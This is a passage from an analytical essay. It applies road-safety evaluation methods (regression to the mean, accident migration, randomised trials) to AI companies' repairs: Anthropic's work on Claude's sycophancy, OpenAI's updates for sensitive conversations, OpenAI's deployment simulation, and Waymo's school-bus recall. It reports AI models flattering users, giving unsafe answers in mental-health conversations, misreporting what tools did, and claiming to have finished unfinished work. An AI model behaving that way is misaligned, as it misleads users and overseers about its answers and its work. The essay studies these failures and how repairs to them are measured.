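This affects how to read the last row of Elvik's table. Suppose a repair in the invented district prevents one of a junction's four expected accidents, and an evaluator measures that correctly. If the evaluator then subtracts the rise at two neighbours without correcting it, the repair will appear to have prevented one accident and caused 1.6. Studies that handled migration this way would show no benefit from repairs that worked. Elvik sorted studies generously and would have counted these as having controlled for migration.

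A programme as large as the Flemish one could test for migration properly. Suppose each of 134 rebuilt junctions prevents one crash a year and has four neighbours that average two crashes each. If all the prevented crashes moved to the neighbours, the neighbours' yearly total would rise from 1,072 to 1,206, an increase about four times the usual chance variation. Real differences between sites and years would make the increase somewhat harder to detect, but several years of data would make up for that. De Pauw and colleagues counted crashes within 100 metres of each junction and did not control for migration, so their 24% reduction could include some crashes that moved further away.

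### What randomised experiments found

Random assignment would settle many of these arguments. Elvik regards it as the only design that controls for every possible distortion, but it is rare in road safety research. A later review, *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies* (Elvik, 2021), found that most of the few experiments showed no effect of the safety measure they tested. Elvik suggests that these results may discourage people from running more experiments.

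This should lower confidence in road safety measures in general. It is weaker evidence about black-spot repairs, because the review covers measures of all kinds and because an experiment can easily miss a real effect. Vogelesang reports Jarrett's argument that even if an authority finds two equally bad sites and tosses a coin to decide which to repair, both will usually have too few accidents for a significant result.

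An experiment needs many sites to detect even a fairly large effect. Suppose untreated sites average two injury accidents a year and the experiment runs for three years after the repair. If the sites were identical apart from the repair, about 37 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction. If their expected counts differ, with an overdispersion of 0.5, the experiment needs about 130 in each group, unless the analysis also uses each site's earlier record. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 250 in each group even if the sites were identical. Few authorities have that many black spots, and most would not leave half of them untreated for three years.

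AI operators can run experiments far more easily, but they would be wise to expect some of the same disappointment.

### How large the effect probably is

After correction for both trend and regression to the mean, the estimated reduction in accidents is 17% in Elvik's review, 24% to 27% in Flanders and 30% in the later Australian evaluation. A serious repair at a well-chosen site can reasonably be expected to reduce injury accidents by 15% to 30%, which is about half or less of the reduction reported in the uncorrected studies in Elvik's review. Serious accidents may fall by more, as they did in Flanders, although the intervals there are wide.

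Elvik's estimate of zero effect makes this range less certain, but is not a reason to abandon it. The estimate rests on few studies and on corrections for accident migration that may not have happened. Some accidents may still have moved to nearby sites, in which case the net benefit to a district would be smaller than the drop at the repaired junction.

The effect at a site depends most on whether it has a fault that an engineer can fix. A junction with moderate traffic and no signals has more room for improvement than a busy one that already has signals. A new roundabout can prevent a large share of injury accidents, while minor changes to existing signals may prevent few.

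Even successful repairs have a limited effect on total accidents, because most accidents happen at places that will never appear on a list of black spots. The 134 Flemish junctions had only 1.1% of the region's injury crashes, so cutting theirs by a quarter reduced the total by about 0.3%. The same reduction at all 649 black spots due for more than minor changes would have cut the total by a little over 1%, assuming they had similar numbers of crashes.

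## What is known about repairs of AI hotspots

AI companies fix failures all the time but seldom publish what happened afterwards. Two have described a repair in enough detail to compare with the road studies. Anthropic tried to make its Claude models flatter people less, and OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. A third case, in which Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, is useful because school districts and regulators kept their own counts.

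### Anthropic's repair of relationship advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations at random from March and April 2026, removed repeat users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It sorted the resulting 37,657 conversations into nine domains, such as health, careers and relationships. A grader then checked them for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users instead of answering frankly.

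The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. It made up 12% of all conversations and had roughly 1,130 sycophantic ones, a third of the total. At spirituality's 38% rate, it would take almost 3,000 conversations to produce as many.

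Chance had little effect on this choice, because with about 4,500 relationship conversations, the margin of error on the 25% is only a little over one percentage point. An empirical Bayes estimate would therefore hardly differ from the raw figure. Grader error is a bigger concern, because staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

Looking for a cause, the researchers found that users pushed back against Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

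Pushback is a plausible trigger, but its higher frequency in conversations about relationships explains very little of the hotspot. If pushback adds nine points to the sycophancy rate, having it in an extra 6% of conversations adds about half a point, while the gap between relationships and the other domains is about 18 points. Pushback may raise the rate more in conversations about relationships than elsewhere, but the published averages don't show its effect by domain. Some of the difference between 18% and 9% may also arise because the grader checked whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that check if someone challenges it.

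For the repair, Anthropic generated artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in typical ways, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude gave two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for its behaviour. Anthropic trained two new models this way, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

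The researchers then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. They gave each new model the start of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and graded what it wrote next. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

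Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused this. Many things change between models, and the researchers had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship conversations for comparison. Sycophancy also fell across the guidance domains as a whole. The relationship training may have taught the model to handle pushback in general, which would fit the evidence that pushback is a weakness everywhere. Opus 4.7 may also be less sycophantic for unrelated reasons.

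### Why a test made of old failures flatters the new model

A test set like Anthropic's can show a large improvement where there is none. Suppose an old model and a new one are run on the same 10,000 requests, and each fails on 296. Each model has 400 hard requests, on which it fails half the time, and it fails on 1% of the others. Only 200 of the hard requests are the same for both models. The operator builds a test set from the 296 requests that the old model failed, then runs both models on it.

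| Kind of request | Number | In the test set | Old model fails again | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both models | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard for the old model only | 200 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Hard for the new model only | 200 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy for both models | 9,400 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 296 | 101 | 53 |

If the operator compares the new model's 53 failures with the original 296, the new model seems to reduce failures by 82%. Much of this apparent improvement is sampling luck, as in any replay of past failures. Running the old model again removes this bias, because both models then give fresh answers.

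But the new model still seems 48% better, with 53 failures against the old model's 101, because the test set has 100 requests that are hard only for the old model and two that are hard only for the new one. More reruns won't change this, since the old model really is worse on these requests.

The size of this second bias has a simple formula. Let $p$ and $q$ be the old and new models' failure probabilities on a random request. Choosing requests that the old model failed makes each request's chance of selection proportional to $p$, so the old model's failure rate on a rerun is $E[p^2]/E[p]$ and the new model's is $E[pq]/E[p]$. If the two models are equally good and their failure probabilities are equally spread out, the gap between these rates is

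$$\frac{E[p^2]-E[pq]}{E[p]} = \frac{E[(p-q)^2]}{2\,E[p]}$$

This can't be negative, so the bias always favours the new model. It disappears only if both models find the same requests equally hard.

Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 on the same kind of test, apparently with fresh answers from both, so the halved rate probably isn't due to sampling luck. Selecting hard inputs could explain part of the drop. This selection bias would be smaller if many of the test conversations came from models other than Opus 4.6, or if models from the same family share more of their hard requests than the two models in the example, as they probably do. Every test also starts with sycophantic replies, which makes it harder to do well, and nobody knows how that affects the comparison. Opus 4.7 is probably less sycophantic than Opus 4.6, but there is no good reason to expect exactly half as much sycophancy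 in ordinary use.

The best check would be to repeat the original survey after users had moved to Opus 4.7, with the same grader and a new random sample of a million conversations. The study doesn't include this check. An easier option is to build the test set from an unrelated model's failures, so that it is less likely to favour either version.

### OpenAI's repair of sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an estimate from live traffic, automatic grades on over 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations in each area, and clinicians' ratings of answers to hard conversations. The table shows all three results as changes in the rate of bad answers.

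| Area | Live traffic | Hard test conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | −65% | −89% (from 73% to 8%) | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −61% (from 23% to 9%) | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | about −80% | −94% (from 50% to 3%) | −42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, but the baseline in the other two columns is the August version of GPT-5, so the clinicians' figures are not a direct check on those columns. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and random disagreement makes any improvement look smaller.

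In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it built its hard tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new, while two tests for self-harm were already in use when the August model came out. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the new tests, but by 47% and 44% on the older ones. The selection bias described above would produce this pattern, because the newest tests were the most likely to contain the August model's own failures. But OpenAI had also worked on self-harm for longer, so there may have been less left to fix.

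The live estimates matter most to users, but OpenAI published them without counts, dates or margins of error. About 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 of them. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how common they are may change materially as its methods improve.

These estimates also include the effects of more than one repair. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% for self-harm to the new model and the additional safeguards together.

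OpenAI seems to have chosen these areas because the harm is severe, not because of one bad month, so regression to the mean is less of a concern than on roads. The improvement is probably real, but its size is much less certain. The estimated effects of road repairs shrank as evaluators controlled for more factors, so the measured improvement here may be too large. It could also be too small, because any false alarms that the update left unchanged would hide part of the improvement.

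In May 2026, OpenAI made a further repair for conversations where signs of danger build up slowly. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Both figures come from internal tests designed to be hard. OpenAI gives no estimate from live traffic and doesn't report the rates before and after the repair. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave far more unsafe answers.

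### Comparing hard tests with live traffic

The best evidence on how far to trust hard tests comes from OpenAI's work on Deployment Simulation, which uses an unreleased model to replay recent conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For each release, they could compare the change on hard prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, the change forecast by replay, and the change in live traffic.

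The table shows these changes between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It leaves out extremist content, because neither model failed on any of the hard prompts for it.

| Kind of failure | Hard prompts | Replay | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −87% | −27% | −53% |
| Help with non-violent crime | −53% | −27% | −44% |
| Sexual content involving minors | −90% | −21% | −23% |
| Harassment | −35% | −15% | −20% |
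| Self-harm | −35% | −82% | −9% |
| Graphic violence | −37% | −44% | +1% |
| Help with violent crime | −49% | −58% | +26% |
| Other sexual content | −41% | −33% | +67% |

The hard prompts overstated the improvement in all eight rows, while replay overstated it in four and understated it in the other four. Some of the live changes are probably noise, since the samples contained only about ten self-harm failures for each model. But the rise in sexual content, from roughly 106 failures to 177, is not noise, and both the hard prompts and replay had indicated a large fall. A developer that had tried to reduce sexual content in GPT-5.2 and checked only the hard prompts would have thought it had succeeded.

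The prompts came from failures of earlier models, so the cause here is probably not that they were selected because GPT-5.1 failed on them. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on all eight sets, although only four of the live failure rates had risen. One possible explanation is that hard prompts mostly measure how readily a model refuses, while many live failures come from more ordinary requests.

Replay's overall record is good, but not as strong as its headline figure of 92% accuracy on the direction of large changes. That figure comes from 13 cases. Replay got 12 right and the hard prompts got 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the failure rate on the hard prompts was always zero and so could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay got 9 out of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7, a difference that could easily be due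 to chance.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before seeing the results. Replay got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right. The team first registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

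According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, which would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7 per 100,000 if the true rate were 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, but it did predict some of the large changes. Answers that misreported what a tool had done rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and replay had forecast 198. A forecast of no change would have given the developer no warning of this increase before release.

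Outsiders can run a weaker version of the same check. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For recent GPT-5 models, the estimated failure rates were typically within about a factor of three of the rates in live use. Errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. A public check might therefore detect a big change in ordinary chat, but it is nearly useless for checking a repair to an agent.

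### Failures that rise elsewhere

OpenAI's October 2025 update gives some reason to look for displacement. Most of the other safety scores in the *Addendum* improved, but the model's factual answers got slightly worse. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, or roughly 120 more errors. The increase is about 2.7 times the standard error for two independent samples, so it is probably real. Nobody has shown that the training on sensitive conversations caused it, and the update may have included other changes.

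The failure rate on the extremism test also rose, from 6.7% to 7.5%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether the increase is more than noise.

Developers also worry that discouraging one shortcut will encourage another. GPT-5.4's record is compatible with this. It asked for needless confirmation less often than GPT-5.2 (18 cases per 100,000 instead of 45), but it misreported its tools three times as often. It also presented browser calculations as searches about three times as often.

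When 20 rates change at once, some will rise while others fall even if the changes are unrelated. A rise in bluffing after the model was trained to stop asking questions therefore does not show that the training caused it. To test whether it did, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the repair and one without, and count both kinds of failure in each.

A repair to one model may also do nothing for the next. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, although replay had forecast a slight fall. These were the slower "Thinking" models, and the October repair was to ChatGPT's default model, so the increase was not caused by that repair wearing off. But it shows that a kind of failure can increase again in one of a company's models after the company has made a serious effort to reduce it in another.

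OpenAI's May 2026 repair gives the model short notes about safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI checked for one possible side effect, that the notes could make the model overcautious in ordinary chats. It reports that people in internal tests showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes. This is a sensible test, but an average across all ordinary chats could hide a problem in a small group, such as novelists writing about suicide.

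### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo described how its cars broke this rule in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

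An update broke something in Waymo's cars that had mostly worked before. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal school bus passing. They installed a fix in all the cars between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

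The school district in Austin, Texas, had doubts about Waymo's fix. In a letter in NHTSA's file, it counted 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received them. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

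These numbers are too small to show whether the fix reduced the rate. If there were five or six school weeks between the district's letter and mid-January, the district would have expected eight or nine new violations at the old rate, and it counted five. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be a 12% to 19% chance of counting five or fewer.

At least one later incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

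The software fix could not have prevented this mistake, so an evaluator should track the repaired fault separately from the total number of failures. The evaluator could also check whether the fix made cars ask remote staff more often. If it did, some of the failures may have moved from the software to the people supervising it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The timing alone does not show that the fix failed, because the periods before and after it are very different in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks. If NHTSA's count runs to the autumn of 2026, it includes perhaps 36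 school weeks after the fix. Even if the fix had cut the weekly rate by 70%, most incidents would then still have come afterwards. Any growth in Waymo's driving would also raise the later count.

NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate for either period. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, it was receiving about 1.7 citations a week linked to the fault. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 over 20 school weeks, and receiving none by chance would be almost impossible. If Waymo's claim is right and the authorities are still issuing citations as readily, something has probably improved since the first fix. Waymo could settle most of the question by publishing how often its cars met a stopped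 school bus each month and how often they failed to wait.
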